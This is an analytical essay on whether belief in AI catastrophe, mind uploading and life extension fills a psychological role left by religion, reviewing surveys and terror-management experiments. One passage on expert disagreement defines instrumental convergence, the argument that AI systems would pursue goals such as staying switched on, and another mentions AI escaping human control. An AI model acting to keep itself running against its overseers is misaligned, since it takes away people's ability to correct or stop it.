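Singler's *Existential Hope and Existential Despair in AI Apocalypticism and Transhumanism* (2019) draws on online and in-person observation of transhumanists and of groups interested in superintelligence. She found varieties of hope and despair in how they talked about the future, and treated anxiety as central to both. This fits the motive claim better than the relief claim, because people whose beliefs reliably calmed them would show less despair. Fieldwork like this is good at showing what a belief can mean to those who hold it, but it does not establish how common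 each feeling is, or how anxious the same people were before they took an interest in AI.

The 2011 LessWrong survey provides a rough check on whether deeper involvement in the community brings more hope of escaping death. It asked for the probability that someone cryonically frozen today (preserved at very low temperature after death) would one day be revived, and the median answer was 10 percent. The most involved members gave a lower probability on average, mainly because fewer of them put it above 50 percent. They should have been the most confident if the community's beliefs worked as a promise of salvation. However, they were more likely to have signed up for cryonics or to be considering it.

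This looks more like buying a lottery ticket than having faith in heaven, though a small hope might still comfort someone who sees no other. Older respondents were also less likely to believe in cryonics or in lifespans of a thousand years. If approaching death drove such hopes, we would expect older people to be more likely to hold them, but they may find these ideas stranger because they grew up before the ideas were popular.

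Individual stories supporting any side are easy to find. One ACX reader said they no longer feared death, but credited ayahuasca, a hallucinogenic drink, which they said had also "obliterated" their atheism.

Surveys of members miss people who have left, which could make belief in AI risk seem more satisfying than it is. In 2019, effective altruists whose interest had declined over the previous year gave disagreement about which causes to prioritise as the second most common reason. One commenter on the movement's forum said they knew many people who had drifted away partly because it was replacing concrete help in the present with what they saw as speculation about the future. If people who find the focus on AI pointless or depressing tend to leave, those who remain will look more convinced, and perhaps more content, than the full group of people who were ever involved.

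### Persuasion by argument

People might also believe in AI risk because they found the arguments convincing. Many effective altruists did not start out focused on AI. In the 2019 survey, 57 percent of those who had changed their main cause had moved away from global poverty, and most of those who switched seem to have moved to protecting the long-term future. People who joined the movement to pay for malaria nets and later came to worry about superintelligence were probably not looking for an apocalypse when they joined. They could have changed their minds because of the arguments, because they wanted to fit in with colleagues they admired, or both.

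A correlation that looks psychological can have an intellectual explanation. In 2011, LessWrong readers who thought a global catastrophe likely were also more likely to believe in aliens, which puzzled the survey's organiser because the same correlation had appeared in 2009. A commenter pointed to the Great Filter, the idea that some obstacle prevents civilisations from spreading through space. If alien life is common but none has visited, the obstacle may lie ahead of humanity rather than behind it, which gives people who believe in aliens a reason to expect disaster. Whether or not the argument is sound, people who know it could hold both beliefs without sharing any emotional need, such as a taste for cosmic drama.

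Familiarity with the arguments also seems to matter to how concerned people who work on AI are about its risks. In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), Field surveyed 111 AI experts about safety concepts, common objections and their reactions to the arguments. The experts fell into two broad camps, one that saw AI as a tool people can control and another that saw it as an agent they might not be able to control. Although 78 percent agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, only 21 percent had heard of "instrumental convergence". This is the argument that AI systems with very different goals would tend to pursue some of the same intermediate ones, such as staying switched on. The least concerned experts were the least familiar with ideas like this.

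Field's survey shows that the experts who knew more about AI safety were also more concerned, at least among those who replied, but it doesn't show that either causes the other. The simplest explanation is that learning the arguments makes experts more worried. But experts who are already worried also have more reason to read about AI safety than those who think the subject is silly. People who agree to answer a long questionnaire about AI risk may also be more interested in it than their colleagues. Still, the survey makes it harder to describe the disagreement purely as a difference in temperament, since the more and less worried experts also differ in what they know.

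Evidence of people changing their minds is better on this point. Attendees at a Harvard event in March 2026 estimated the risk from AI before and after it. Among the 89 whose two answers could be matched, the median estimate rose from 50 to 70 percent. Their upbringing, religion and need for meaning can hardly have changed during the event, so something there must have changed their views, or at least their answers.

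The size of the change is less certain than it appears from the figures. People chose to attend, and a median of 50 percent at the start means that many already took the danger very seriously. A similar event for sceptical engineers might have raised the median much less, or lowered it. Those who were unmoved or annoyed may also have been less likely to answer the second time. No comparison group attended a different event, so the effect of the arguments can't be separated from the effect of the speakers' charm or the wish to agree with the rest of the room. The two answers also don't show whether the higher estimate lasted.

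The result also does not refute the motive claim, because persuasion and motivated belief can work together. Anxiety or a search for meaning could lead someone to attend an event about the end of humanity, while the arguments heard there determine what that person believes afterwards. Needs can also affect how closely people examine an argument. A lonely student who hopes to join the speakers' circle may accept a weak step that a contented one would question. Needs can also help preserve a belief they did not produce. A person who first accepted the conclusion because of the evidence may later hold on to it because their career and friendships have come to depend on it.

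Belief in AI risk can rest on good arguments and also meet psychological needs, though defenders sometimes treat good arguments as proof that psychology plays no part, and critics sometimes treat a psychological benefit as proof that the arguments don't matter. The organiser of a talk on AI risk could learn more by measuring attendees' loneliness, fear of death, search for meaning and religious history beforehand, and randomly assigning half of them to a talk on another subject. If the AI talk changed the views of lonely and contented people by the same amount, needs would have had little influence on persuasion, at least in the short run. If it mainly changed the views of people who were searching for meaning or had recently left a religion, critics would have evidence that needs affect persuasion, which counts of atheists can't provide.

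## Mind uploading and life extension as replacements for an afterlife

The need for a substitute is easier to study where an earthly hope closely matches a religious one, and the closest match is the hope of not dying. Mind uploading would copy a person's mind into a computer, where it could continue after the body died. Indefinite life extension would use medicine to keep repairing the damage of ageing, so that nobody would have to die of old age.

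Some religious leaders see such hopes as a poor substitute for heaven. In 2010 Pope Benedict XVI spoke against the desire to postpone death indefinitely and warned that endless life on earth "would be no paradise". If the substitution hypothesis is right, people who fear death or expect no afterlife should be keener on both technologies, and reminders of death should make them keener still. Hearing that the technologies are coming should also comfort them. Psychologists have tested all these predictions, but never by asking participants whether AI will deliver the technologies.

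### Who approves of mind uploading

*What makes people approve or condemn mind upload technology?* (Laakasuo, Drosinou and colleagues, 2018) describes four studies in which 952 people in the United States and Finland judged a story modelled on one by Moravec. In the story, a scientist injects himself with tiny machines (in later versions he swallows them) that replace his brain cells one by one and copy each cell's workings to a computer. His body collapses and he wakes up inside the computer. Participants rated statements such as "There was nothing wrong with the scientist's actions" on a seven-point scale.

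Only one of the four studies measured death anxiety, in 221 visitors to a Finnish public library. Each extra point on a seven-point scale was associated with 0.15 more points of approval (confidence interval 0.01 to 0.29), after controlling for age, gender, interest in science fiction and attitudes to suicide. In the final analysis, which included moral values and sensitivity to sexual disgust, the coefficient was 0.11 and the interval included zero. The association is in the direction the motive claim predicts, but the evidence is weak. Across the studies, older people also condemned uploading more than younger people did, although they have less time left to live.

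Laakasuo's team also concluded that people who condemn suicide are more accepting of uploading, and inferred that people see uploading as a way to extend life rather than end it. But according to the article, higher scores on the suicide questionnaire meant greater approval of suicide. If that is correct, people who accept suicide are actually more accepting of uploading. They may be more willing to let others do what they like with their own bodies.

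Religious people approved of mind uploading less, but this may reflect their moral values rather than their belief in an afterlife. Among 268 Americans, each extra point of religiosity was associated with 0.18 more points of disapproval, or 0.11 after the researchers controlled for moral purity, the weight people give to decency, chastity and sanctity. In a Finnish sample of 160, religiosity no longer predicted disapproval once they controlled for moral values. Religious Finns seem to have objected on moral grounds that a nonreligious person could share.

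In a larger study, *Would you exchange your soul for immortality?* (2023), Laakasuo, Sundvall and colleagues gave a similar story to 1,007 people recruited online and asked them what happens to the conscious personality at death. Average approval of the scientist was 4.58 out of 7 among people who thought it ceases for good, 4.21 among those who were unsure, and 3.91 among those who believed it survives in some form.

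The order fits the substitution hypothesis, but the averages don't suggest much longing. The midpoint of the scale is 4, so nonbelievers approved only mildly and believers were close to neutral. The gap of two thirds of a point could mean that not expecting an afterlife draws people towards uploading, or equally that religious teaching puts believers off it.

Laakasuo, Sundvall and colleagues give a reason to take the second possibility seriously. They point out that most people don't need glasses, but hardly anyone condemns those who wear them. Similarly, expecting heaven may explain why someone has no use for uploading, but not why they would think it wrong. The researchers suggest that believers may see the scientist's act as a kind of suicide, or as making a decision about life and death that belongs to God. If so, it is the believers' view that needs explaining, and nonbelievers need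 not be using uploading to replace an afterlife.

Unlike the surveys of people who fear AI catastrophe, this study measured whether participants found life meaningful. It divided meaning into comprehension (life makes sense), purpose (life has goals) and mattering (one's existence is significant, even in so big a universe). Participants who scored higher on any of the three tended to approve less of uploading, but the correlations for comprehension and purpose were tiny, at −0.09 and −0.08. The correlation for mattering was −0.19, which accounts for a little under 4 percent of the variation in approval. Each extra point of mattering went with 0.18 fewer points of approval, and only mattering still predicted approval when all three parts were analysed together.

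People who felt insignificant were somewhat more favourable to uploading, as the motive claim predicts. Laakasuo and Sundvall's team suggests that people who feel that they matter may be confident of leaving a legacy. Someone who already has this symbolic immortality would have less use for the technological kind. Consistent with this, among people who were unsure about an afterlife, those who felt that they mattered judged uploading much as believers did, while those who felt insignificant judged it like nonbelievers.

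But earlier research has also linked mattering to the belief that the body has divine qualities, which would be a reason to object to replacing its brain cells with machines. That purpose made so little difference is also a problem for critics, since a life without purpose is largely what they mean by a hole left by religion. The researchers did not preregister these analyses and call them exploratory.

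### Life extension in larger surveys

The only nationally representative evidence concerns longer life rather than immortality. For *Living to 120 and Beyond* (2013), Pew Research Center surveyed 2,012 American adults about treatments that would slow ageing and let the average person live to at least 120. Thirty-eight percent said they would want such treatment for themselves, and 56 percent said they would not. The median ideal lifespan was 90 years, and only 9 percent chose more than 100.

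Having no religion made little difference to whether people thought the treatments would be good for society:

| Group | Good for society |
|---|---|
| Black Protestants | 54% |
| Hispanic Catholics | 44% |
| No religious affiliation | 43% |
| All adults | 41% |
| White mainline Protestants | 41% |
| White evangelical Protestants | 34% |
| White Catholics | 31% |

White evangelicals and white Catholics were less favourable towards life extension than people without a religion, as the prevalence claim predicts. But Black Protestants were more favourable than either. Belief in God and attendance at services were related to people's views "only weakly, if at all". This is evidence against the idea that Americans who lose their religion generally start hoping for longer lives on earth. It is weaker evidence against the idea that a few of them hope for immortality, because forty more years is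 far short of living forever. More than half of those interviewed had never heard of the possibility before, so many were giving a first reaction.

*Women Want the Heavens, Men Want the Earth* (Lifshin, Helm and colleagues, 2019) found a clearer link with religion in four questionnaire studies totalling 5,000 undergraduates. In every study, men supported indefinite life extension more than women did, while women believed more in an afterlife. At first sight, men and women seem to be pursuing the same goal in different ways.

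Lifshin told Dolan (2020), in *Why do men support life extension technologies more than women?*, that religiosity explained only a small part of the gap between men and women. Attitudes to science explained a larger part, and most of the gap remained unexplained. This is evidence against the idea that women are less interested in life extension because they already expect to live on after death, since the gap should then largely disappear between equally religious men and women. The gap also may not exist everywhere, since men and women in Pew Research Center's national sample were about equally likely to think that much longer lives would be good for society.

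### Science fiction as a rival explanation

Interest in science fiction predicts approval of mind uploading more reliably than fear of death does. Laakasuo and colleagues found the relationship in all four of their studies. Among the library visitors who also answered questions about death, each extra point of interest in science fiction went with 0.26 to 0.36 more points of approval, depending on which other variables the analysis included. That is roughly twice the coefficient for death anxiety, and the relationship remained clear in every version of the analysis.

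*Don't be too proud of this technological terror you've constructed* (Brooks, Rehbein and colleagues, 2024) compared 327 students in Texas with more than 6,500 members of fan communities. Participants rated five statements about using technology to extend life or improve humans, including one about uploading one's mind to a supercomputer before death. On a scale from 1 to 7, Star Wars fans averaged 4.77 and students 2.89. Anime fans and furries (fans of animal characters with human traits) scored in between. Most of the students were women and most of the fans were men, but this does not explain most of the gap, since male Star Wars fans averaged 5.00 and male students 3.32.

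The scores for the separate statements, more than the total, suggest that escape from death was not the main attraction of transhumanism. Across the whole sample, the two most popular statements were about using technology to evolve humankind (4.90) and using nanotechnology to enhance human abilities (4.59). The statements that offered longer life scored lower, with gene therapy against ageing at 4.31, uploading at 3.65 and cloning to extend life at 3.37. Cloning and uploading may have scored badly because they sound stranger or less likely to work, but in that case the wish to live on was not strong enough to overcome those doubts.

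Familiarity is the simplest explanation of why fans are so favourable. Someone who has watched characters move between bodies for years will find the idea less disturbing than someone who first meets it in a questionnaire. Causation could also run the other way, since people who dislike being mortal may seek out stories in which technology defeats death.

Brooks and colleagues raise another possibility, that fan communities can themselves take on the role of a religion. Star Wars fans, for example, have founded a Jedi movement with its own temples. But the researchers did not measure participants' religion or fear of death, so their data can't distinguish fans who are making up for a lack of faith from religious fans who don't fear death.

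### Experiments on reminders of death

Unlike surveys, experiments can show whether thinking about death changes people's views of these technologies. *Mortality salience, religiosity, and indefinite life extension* (Pyszczynski, Greenberg and colleagues, 2017) tested the effects of a reminder of death and of an essay arguing that indefinite life extension was plausible. Among less religious participants, each lowered belief in an afterlife and raised support for life extension. Statistical analysis suggested that the fall in afterlife belief accounted for the rise in support.

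Of these experiments, this one comes closest to showing one hope replacing another. Terror management theory predicts the effect of the death reminder for people with little faith in heaven. The effect is also consistent with some of the other experiments on nonreligious people, in which reminders of death lowered religious belief.

The essay's effect is easier to explain without appealing to fear. People who have just read that a treatment could work are likely to support it more, and people who think they may not have to die have less reason to count on heaven. If so, the technology weakened religious belief, while critics claim the reverse, that losing religion makes people want the technology. The statistical analysis doesn't show which attitude changed first, because both were outcomes of the same prompts and a change in either could have led to the change in the other.

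In *Natural, But Not Supernatural, Literal Immortality Affirmation Attenuates Mortality Salience Effects*, Vail, Soenke and colleagues (2020) tested whether the promise of survival protects atheists from the effects of thinking about death. Their reanalysis of earlier data was ambiguous, so they ran two new experiments.

In the first study, 382 atheists read material that either confirmed or denied an afterlife. Some then received a reminder of death and the rest a prompt on another topic, and all could then defend their secular worldview. In the second study, 360 atheists read either that there is an afterlife or that medicine could extend life indefinitely, then went through the same steps. Atheists who had read that there is an afterlife defended their worldview more strongly if they had been reminded of death. Among those who had read about life extension, the reminder had no such effect.

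This result supports part of the relief claim. Atheists can't take comfort in a heaven they don't believe in, but they can believe in medical life extension, and the prospect of it seems to have had the effect that the theory predicts for a promise of immortality. However, worldview defence is only an indirect sign of comfort, so the result does not show that these atheists felt less afraid.

It also isn't clear which part of the medical message had the effect. Reading about scientists conquering ageing could make atheists expect a longer life, but it could also support the belief, which many of them already hold, that science is powerful. They may then feel no need to defend their worldview. To separate the two explanations, the second experiment would have needed another group who read about an impressive technology unrelated to death.

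The article on life extension could cancel the effect of the death reminder only if the reminder had an effect, and both the Many Labs 4 project and Treger and colleagues failed to find the usual effect of such reminders. Vail's team had four groups in each experiment, with about 90 to 95 people per group, fewer than half the number that Chen and colleagues recommend.

### Thoughts of death in men and women

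In *Afterlife Beliefs, Life Extension and Gender* (2024), Lifshin, Greenberg and colleagues report a study from autumn 2013 in which they asked 110 American students, 76 women and 34 men, to write about their own death. Each student then read one of three articles. One argued for indefinite life extension, one presented evidence for consciousness after death, and one was about teleportation, an unrelated technology.

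The article on life extension said that biological immortality was "within our reach" and that people then under 30 would be able to live for up to a thousand years. This promise applied to the participants, who were about 19 years old on average. The article also explained how repeated treatments could stay ahead of ageing. The first might give middle-aged people another 30 years, during which researchers would develop better ones, and so on without end.

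After a delay, the students did a word-completion task like the one in the replication by Rife and colleagues, with six possible death words. The average number of death words was:

| Article | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| Life extension | 1.58 | 2.36 |
| Teleportation | 2.13 | 2.13 |
| Consciousness after death | 2.65 | 1.97 |

According to the paper's summary, reading about life extension significantly reduced thoughts of death among men compared with the control condition. The detailed results support this only if the control is the article about life after death. Men who read about life extension also produced fewer death words than men who read about teleportation, but that difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.21). Part of the significant difference therefore comes from the high score of men who read about life after death, which may have kept death on their minds. None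 of the differences among women was significant.

The effect is also suspiciously large. In the much larger replication, writing about death added an average of 0.17 death words. The gap between Lifshin's two groups of men was 1.07 words, about six times as large. Reading an article is unlikely to remove far more thoughts of death than a death reminder normally creates. With about 11 men per article, a few unusual answers could have produced much of the gap.

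The comparison between religious and nonreligious students was the most important test of the substitution hypothesis. Lifshin and colleagues predicted that the article on life extension would have the strongest effect on less religious students, who could not rely on a belief in heaven. They found no such difference on any of their measures of religion, though the sample was too small to rule one out.

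Another set of experiments complicates the idea that the prospect of a longer life calms people. Helm, Lifshin and colleagues (2022), in *Will Life Extension Affect Our Social Judgments?*, found that people wanted harsher punishments for wrongdoers when led to think indefinite life extension was plausible than when led to think it was implausible. Subliminal reminders of death also made people harsher, so if the promise of a longer life protected them from the fear of death, it should have made them more lenient.

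One explanation is that people who might live for centuries have more to lose. Lifshin raised a similar idea with Dolan, asking whether people who could stop ageing would worry more about other causes of death. A believer in an AI utopia could be in the same position, because dying in a car crash the year before a cure for ageing would be a much greater loss than dying in a world where everyone dies anyway.

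### Having more to gain

Different expectations about what follows death explain most of the survey results more simply than a hidden fear of death does. Suppose a treatment would add 500 healthy years to a life of 80. Someone who thinks death is the end would exist for about seven times as long. The treatment would add nothing to the infinite total of someone who expects eternal happiness in heaven, and it would delay the best part. The two people could fear death equally and still have good reason to disagree about the treatment. Laakasuo, Sundvall and colleagues similarly remark that a believer's disapproval of uploading can be seen as rational, given what the believer expects.

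The same reasoning can explain the result on death anxiety without appealing to an unconscious motive. People who are more distressed by the thought of dying have more reason to approve of a way to avoid it, just as people who are afraid of flying have more reason to support building railways.

Heaven and life extension could still be substitutes in the economist's sense, as tea and coffee are, because someone who can't have one has more reason to want the other. This modest form of the substitution hypothesis is probably true of some people, but it only explains why they want a cure for death. Critics usually make the stronger claim that the need for comfort leads people to believe a cure is coming when the evidence doesn't justify that belief.

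The experiments could in principle distinguish between these explanations, because a reminder of death contains no new information about medicine. If people support life extension more after writing about their own death, something other than a new assessment of its benefits may be the cause. But the reminder could also just make them think of a reason they already had. Describing a house fire would probably make people keener on fire insurance, but that wouldn't show that insurance meets a religious need.

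The results from Vail and colleagues are harder to explain this way. Someone who would gain from a longer life has no obvious reason to become less defensive about secular opinions after reading that a longer life is possible. Their second experiment is therefore the best evidence that a technological promise can meet some of the same psychological needs as belief in an afterlife. It is also a good candidate for a large replication that adds a neutral article.

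### Approving of a technology and expecting it

Almost all of this research measured whether people approve of a technology, but AI utopian belief is an expectation about the future. A reader could approve of the scientist in the story but consider uploading impossible, or expect uploading within decades and be horrified by it.

In Pew Research Center's survey, 38 percent of adults said they would want treatment to live to 120, but only 25 percent thought the average American would live that long by 2050. At least a third of those who wanted the treatment therefore did not expect such lifespans by then. Yet 69 percent of adults expected a cure for most cancers by the same date, so the doubt did not reflect general pessimism about medicine. Most people seem able to want a longer life without persuading themselves that they will get one.

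People who expected much longer lifespans were also somewhat more inclined to want treatment. Wishful thinking could produce that link, but so could reluctance to accept a treatment that people can't imagine working. According to *Would you exchange your soul for immortality?*, the research on life extension and religiosity also found that more religious people considered medical immortality less plausible. A judgment of plausibility is closer to a forecast than approval is, but trust in science could explain the finding as well as a need for comfort could.

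None of these studies measured participants' forecasts about AI. Lifshin's team used an article about extending life with stem cells, gene therapy and tissue engineering, and the uploading story relied on microscopic machines. Kurzweil's readers are said to believe more specifically that machine intelligence will soon make death optional. Researchers could test whether fear contributes to that belief by giving half of a large sample a reminder of death, then asking everyone for the probability that AI will end death from ageing by 2050. If the reminder raised nonbelievers' estimates, having more to gain would not justify the increase, because a person's own mortality is no evidence about what AI can do.

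## Indirect evidence from aliens, predictions of extinction and automation

Some of the most direct tests of whether other beliefs can serve the same purposes as religion come from research on subjects other than AI. Psychologists have studied what makes people believe in aliens, accept that humanity will die out or trust science, and whether people who live and work with machines lose their faith in God. These findings apply to beliefs about AI only where those beliefs offer believers similar things and have similar amounts of evidence behind them.

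### Aliens and the need for meaning

In *We are not alone*, Routledge, Abeyta and Roylance (2017) tested a version of the substitution hypothesis in which aliens take the place of God. They proposed that less religious people find less meaning in life, look for more, and so become open to stories about advanced beings who watch and interfere with the earth.

In their first study, 274 American undergraduates read an essay supposedly written by an Oxford philosopher. Some read an argument that human life is meaningless and insignificant in the cosmos, and the rest read about the limitations of computers. Everyone then rated from 1 to 9 how much they agreed with three statements: that intelligent life exists on other planets, that "UFOs are real", and that the government is hiding what it knows about aliens. The average was 4.71 after the essay on meaninglessness and 3.96 after the essay on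 computers (p = 0.005). Both averages were below the midpoint of 5, on the sceptical side, and the difference between them was smaller than the difference between men (4.80) and women (3.82).

This result supports the motive claim better than a survey could, because the researchers changed students' sense of meaning instead of just measuring it. But the Templeton Foundation's article on Routledge's work described an effect on nonbelievers, whereas the published experiment found one among students in general. If most of those students were Christians, as in the second study, the essay probably also made some religious students more open to aliens, even though they had no missing religion to replace.

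The essay may also have worked without creating any need, because someone who has just read how tiny humanity is in the universe may conclude that so large a place must contain other intelligent life. In three similar studies, with 1,504 participants altogether, researchers threatened people's sense of meaning and found no increase in magical thinking or magical beliefs. In the third study, however, people with a stronger need for meaning held more such beliefs, particularly if they were atheists.

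The second study by Routledge and colleagues compared 463 Christian students with 38 atheists and 36 agnostics. Christians averaged 4.74 on the same three statements, atheists 5.61 and agnostics 5.96. Across the whole sample, students who were more religious tended to believe less in aliens, with a correlation of −0.27. This fits the hypothesis, but a Christian who thinks God made the earth specially for humans has a reason to doubt claims about aliens whether or not they find life meaningful.

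The third and fourth studies tested the full chain, from low religiosity to low presence of meaning, then to more search for meaning, and finally to belief in aliens. For each pair, the table shows the estimated change in the second item associated with a one-point increase in the first, in points on each scale, with 95 percent confidence intervals.

| Link | Third study (129 students) | Fourth study (206 students) |
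|---|---|---|
| Religiosity and presence of meaning | 0.33 (0.19 to 0.46) | 0.26 (0.15 to 0.37) |
| Presence of meaning and search for meaning | −0.43 (−0.65 to −0.20) | −0.54 (−0.72 to −0.37) |
| Search for meaning and belief in aliens | 0.35 (0.07 to 0.62) | 0.13 (0.03 to 0.24) |
| Whole chain | −0.05 (−0.14 to −0.01) | −0.02 (−0.05 to −0.003) |

The last row is the product of the three above it. Every link has the predicted sign and an interval that excludes zero, but the chain as a whole is very weak. Religiosity was scored from 1 to 6. In the third study, the chain would lead a student with the lowest possible religiosity score to score only a quarter of a point higher on the nine-point scale of belief in aliens than a student with the highest. In both studies, the chain accounted for about an eighth of the total relationship between religiosity and belief in aliens. Routledge and colleagues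 acknowledge the effects were small and think aliens are probably not a major source of meaning for most nonreligious people.

Less religious students felt that their lives had less meaning, but they were hardly any more likely to be searching for it (correlations of −0.07 and −0.03). Many students with little religion and less sense of meaning were apparently not looking for anything, unlike the people critics describe, who have lost God and want something to replace him. Both studies also questioned people only once, so the order of the links in the chain is an assumption.

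One result supports the hypothesis. In the third study, belief in aliens did not correlate significantly with satisfaction with life, so general unhappiness probably doesn't explain the link between that belief and meaning. The surveys of people who fear AI could not rule out general distress in this way.

### Visiting aliens and life elsewhere

Döbler, El Amri and Carbon (2023), in *Is there anybody out there?*, object that two of the three statements about aliens concern UFOs or a government cover-up. A person can believe that intelligent life exists somewhere without believing that it has ever come here. Routledge's team accept the distinction and say they were interested in the paranormal belief, which no good evidence supports. Yet their first statement was about intelligent life in general, a claim that a scientist might reasonably accept. In the fourth study, all 11 statements were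 about visits and cover-ups, and belief still correlated with search for meaning, though less strongly (0.18, compared with 0.28 in the third study). The only experiment used the three mixed statements.

Döbler and colleagues surveyed 130 people, mostly university students, about their belief in extraterrestrial life. They found no consistent correlation between that belief and either loneliness or a need for definite answers. People who took part in religious activities more often were less likely to believe. The survey was too small to rule out weak relationships, and it did not measure the need for meaning. But it suggests that religious people can differ from others on a question about the universe for reasons largely unrelated to loneliness.

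The distinction matters for AI because a belief calls for more psychological explanation when the evidence for it is poor. Almost nothing supports the idea that governments are hiding alien visitors, so there is reason to ask what else attracts people to it. Informed people disagree about whether intelligent life exists elsewhere and whether advanced AI will escape human control, and a person can reach either answer to each question by weighing arguments. The closest AI equivalent of belief in a UFO cover-up might be a conviction that some company has already built a godlike machine and is hiding it. Even if a threat to meaning strengthened that conviction, the same threat would not necessarily raise an engineer's p(doom).

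Belief in aliens who take an interest in humanity could make people feel less alone and part of a larger story, as could belief in a benevolent superintelligence. The comparison therefore suits AI utopian belief fairly well, but it suits belief in AI catastrophe less well, because a machine that kills everyone offers no companionship. An earlier paper from Routledge's team, *An existential function of evil* (Routledge, Abeyta and Roylance, 2016), suggests that belief in evil forces, though unpleasant, may contribute to a sense that life has meaning. If this is right, fear of AI could also provide meaning without providing comfort.

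To repeat the essay experiment with AI, researchers would need a different control essay. The original is about the limitations of computers, and reading it may itself lower students' expectations of AI.

### Who accepts a forecast of extinction

A forecast of human extinction is much closer to AI existential risk than a story about flying saucers. *It's the End of the World and I Feel Fine* (Lifshin, Greenberg and colleagues, 2016) reports five studies in which people read an article predicting the end of humanity. Terror management theory predicts that such an article will be less threatening to people who expect their souls to survive death than to people who hope only to be remembered.

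According to *Belief in the immortal soul makes believers more accepting of end-of-the-world scenarios* (Levesque, 2016), participants thought the research was about personality and how people evaluate scientific articles, and they had answered questions about their religion weeks before. In the first study, firm believers in an immortal soul resisted the article less than others did. In the second, 81 people also read an unrelated scientific article. Those with strong and weak belief in a soul accepted that article about equally, so soul believers were not just more willing to agree with anything scientific.

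The other three studies tested what happened when believers thought about a different kind of immortality. In the third study, some of the 80 participants first filled in a questionnaire that made them think about symbolic immortality. Soul believers who filled it in agreed less with the extinction article than those who did not. In the fourth study, with 144 people, the same questionnaire lowered soul believers' agreement compared with thinking about either their own death or severe dental pain. In the fifth, with 74 people, the researchers moved the end of humanity to between 50 and 200 years away, so that it would not kill readers' friends, children or likely grandchildren. Both effects remained, which suggests that readers were not simply worried about their families.

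If the same is true of AI, people who believe in a soul should find extinction by machines easier to accept than atheists do, which is the opposite of what critics say. The result also agrees with Billet's survey, in which nonreligious people thought the end of the world was further off than religious groups did.

The evidence is fairly thin, however. The fourth study divided 144 people among three conditions and then compared stronger and weaker believers within each, so the groups were small. Researchers can't randomly assign belief in a soul, and many believers belong to churches that already teach that the world will end. They may have accepted the article because it agreed with their religion, and having people read an unrelated article can't test that possibility. The questionnaire on symbolic immortality is better evidence because the researchers controlled who received it. But thinking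 about their influence on the future could also lead people to picture a future with humans in it, which would make extinction seem less likely for reasons unrelated to fear.

Andy Scott, then at the University of Alberta, asked Americans how long the United States would last. Among those who identified strongly with the country, a reminder of death led to longer estimates only if they had little belief in literal immortality. Dolan (2021) reports in *New study sheds light on the interplay between belief in an afterlife* that people without such a belief are also more likely to seek symbolic immortality by merging their identity with their nation.

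Scott's result is especially relevant to AI because participants made a forecast, as people do when they state a p(doom). It suggests that secular people who think about death become more optimistic about the survival of whatever will outlast them, which fits the theory's prediction that a reminder of death should lower most people's p(doom). Some nonbelievers also seem to find an adequate source of immortality in a nation, so they would not need a machine to provide one. These experiments use the kind of death reminder that has failed in large replications, so this prediction also needs to be tested before anyone relies on it.

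A person's existing worldview may determine the direction of the effect. In Routledge, Abeyta and Roylance's *Death and end times* (2018), a reminder of death strengthened belief in religious prophecies of the apocalypse among people high in religious fundamentalism and weakened it among people low in it. The belief apparently offered the second group no psychological benefit. The theory predicts a similar split between groups committed to the idea of AI catastrophe and the general public.

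Researchers disagree about whether literal or symbolic immortality matters more. A thesis from North Dakota State University, *Literal vs. Symbolic Immortality*, concluded that feelings of symbolic immortality generally protect people better against concerns about death than feelings of literal immortality do. If so, believing in human extinction would weaken that protection even for someone who expects to go to heaven.

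### A threat to meaning and the apocalypse

The only experiment of this kind that favours the substitution hypothesis is reported in a 2019 conference poster. Kaslon, Abeyta and Routledge, in *The Existential Function of Apocalyptic Beliefs*, proposed that expecting the end of the world can give meaning to people who lack it. They either threatened or strengthened 141 undergraduates' sense of meaning, then had them respond to an article about the apocalypse, for example by rating whether a world-ending event in their lifetime was a realistic possibility. Students whose sense of meaning was threatened believed in the apocalypse more, but only if they had reported little meaning in their lives.

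Critics of AI risk would predict this pattern, but the result is weak evidence for their view. The study strengthened the comparison group's sense of meaning, which could have made the apocalypse less believable to that group and produced the difference even if the threat had no effect. Answers to the four questions about the apocalypse were also not very consistent. Their reliability (a measure of consistency with a maximum of 1) was 0.65, and researchers usually want at least 0.7.

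In a second study, of 206 undergraduates, Kaslon and colleagues expected a threat to meaning to make cynical students more favourable to doomsday prepping, such as stockpiling guns and ammunition. The threat had no significant effect on cynical students, but it made less cynical students less favourable. The reliability of the prepping scale was only 0.54. In their poster, the researchers nevertheless conclude that both studies support the idea that apocalyptic beliefs provide meaning, though they recommend a larger, preregistered study.

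The first result need not contradict the research on souls, because extinction could both threaten a person's hope of being remembered and make their life feel more dramatic. But calling a disaster realistic in a questionnaire is very different from finding a purpose in it.

### Belief in science under stress

Many secular people already have confidence in science, which might comfort them. In *Scientific faith*, Farias, Newheiser and colleagues (2013) measured this confidence with ten statements, including "All the tasks human beings face are soluble by science". They gave the questionnaire to 52 rowers about 40 minutes before a race and to 48 at a training session. On a scale from 1 to 6, the rowers about to compete averaged 4.03 and those in training 3.54. The rowers about to compete might have scored higher because they were thinking about their scientific training methods, though Farias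 and colleagues point out that such methods should be even more prominent in training. The researchers did not decide who raced, so the two groups may also have differed in other ways.

In their second experiment, the researchers randomly assigned 60 staff and students at two British universities to write about either their own death (31 people) or dental pain (29 people). Belief in science averaged 3.94 in the death group and 3.41 in the dental pain group. Religiosity was low in both groups and did not differ between them. The gap in belief in science is about 0.6 standard deviations, which is suspiciously large for an experiment this small. When the researchers analysed belief in science together with a second outcome, the belief that genes and environment determine behaviour, the overall effect fell just short of significance (p = 0.069).

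Even if the result is sound, it is weak evidence about whether fear would make an atheist more optimistic or more pessimistic about AI. Most of the statements rank science above other ways of knowing and do not predict that the future will be good. Farias and colleagues note that someone can trust science and still be deeply pessimistic about the future. More trust in science might make a person hope for a cure for ageing, or take a computer scientist's warning about extinction more seriously.

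Belief in progress is a better comparison for AI utopian belief because it is hopeful. *Public faith in science in the United States*, an article on the early months of COVID-19, cites research in which people put in situations where they had little control came to believe more in scientific progress. This supports the idea that some people look to technology for reassurance. But expecting vaccines to keep improving is much more modest than expecting AI to abolish death.

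Farias and colleagues did not test whether affirming a belief in science made anyone calmer. *An Evaluation of the Belief in Science Scale* cites other research in which people who believed more strongly in science were happier, less stressed and less anxious about death. These findings are correlations, and people with comfortable lives may have more reason to think well of science.

### Automation and the decline of religion

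In *Exposure to automation explains religious declines*, Jackson, Yam and colleagues (2023) asked whether technology leads people to lose their religion. This reverses the order in the substitution hypothesis, in which people who lose their religion turn to technology. People have long used religion for practical purposes, such as predicting the weather or curing an illness. If machines do these jobs, people may pray less, and belief may weaken as a result.

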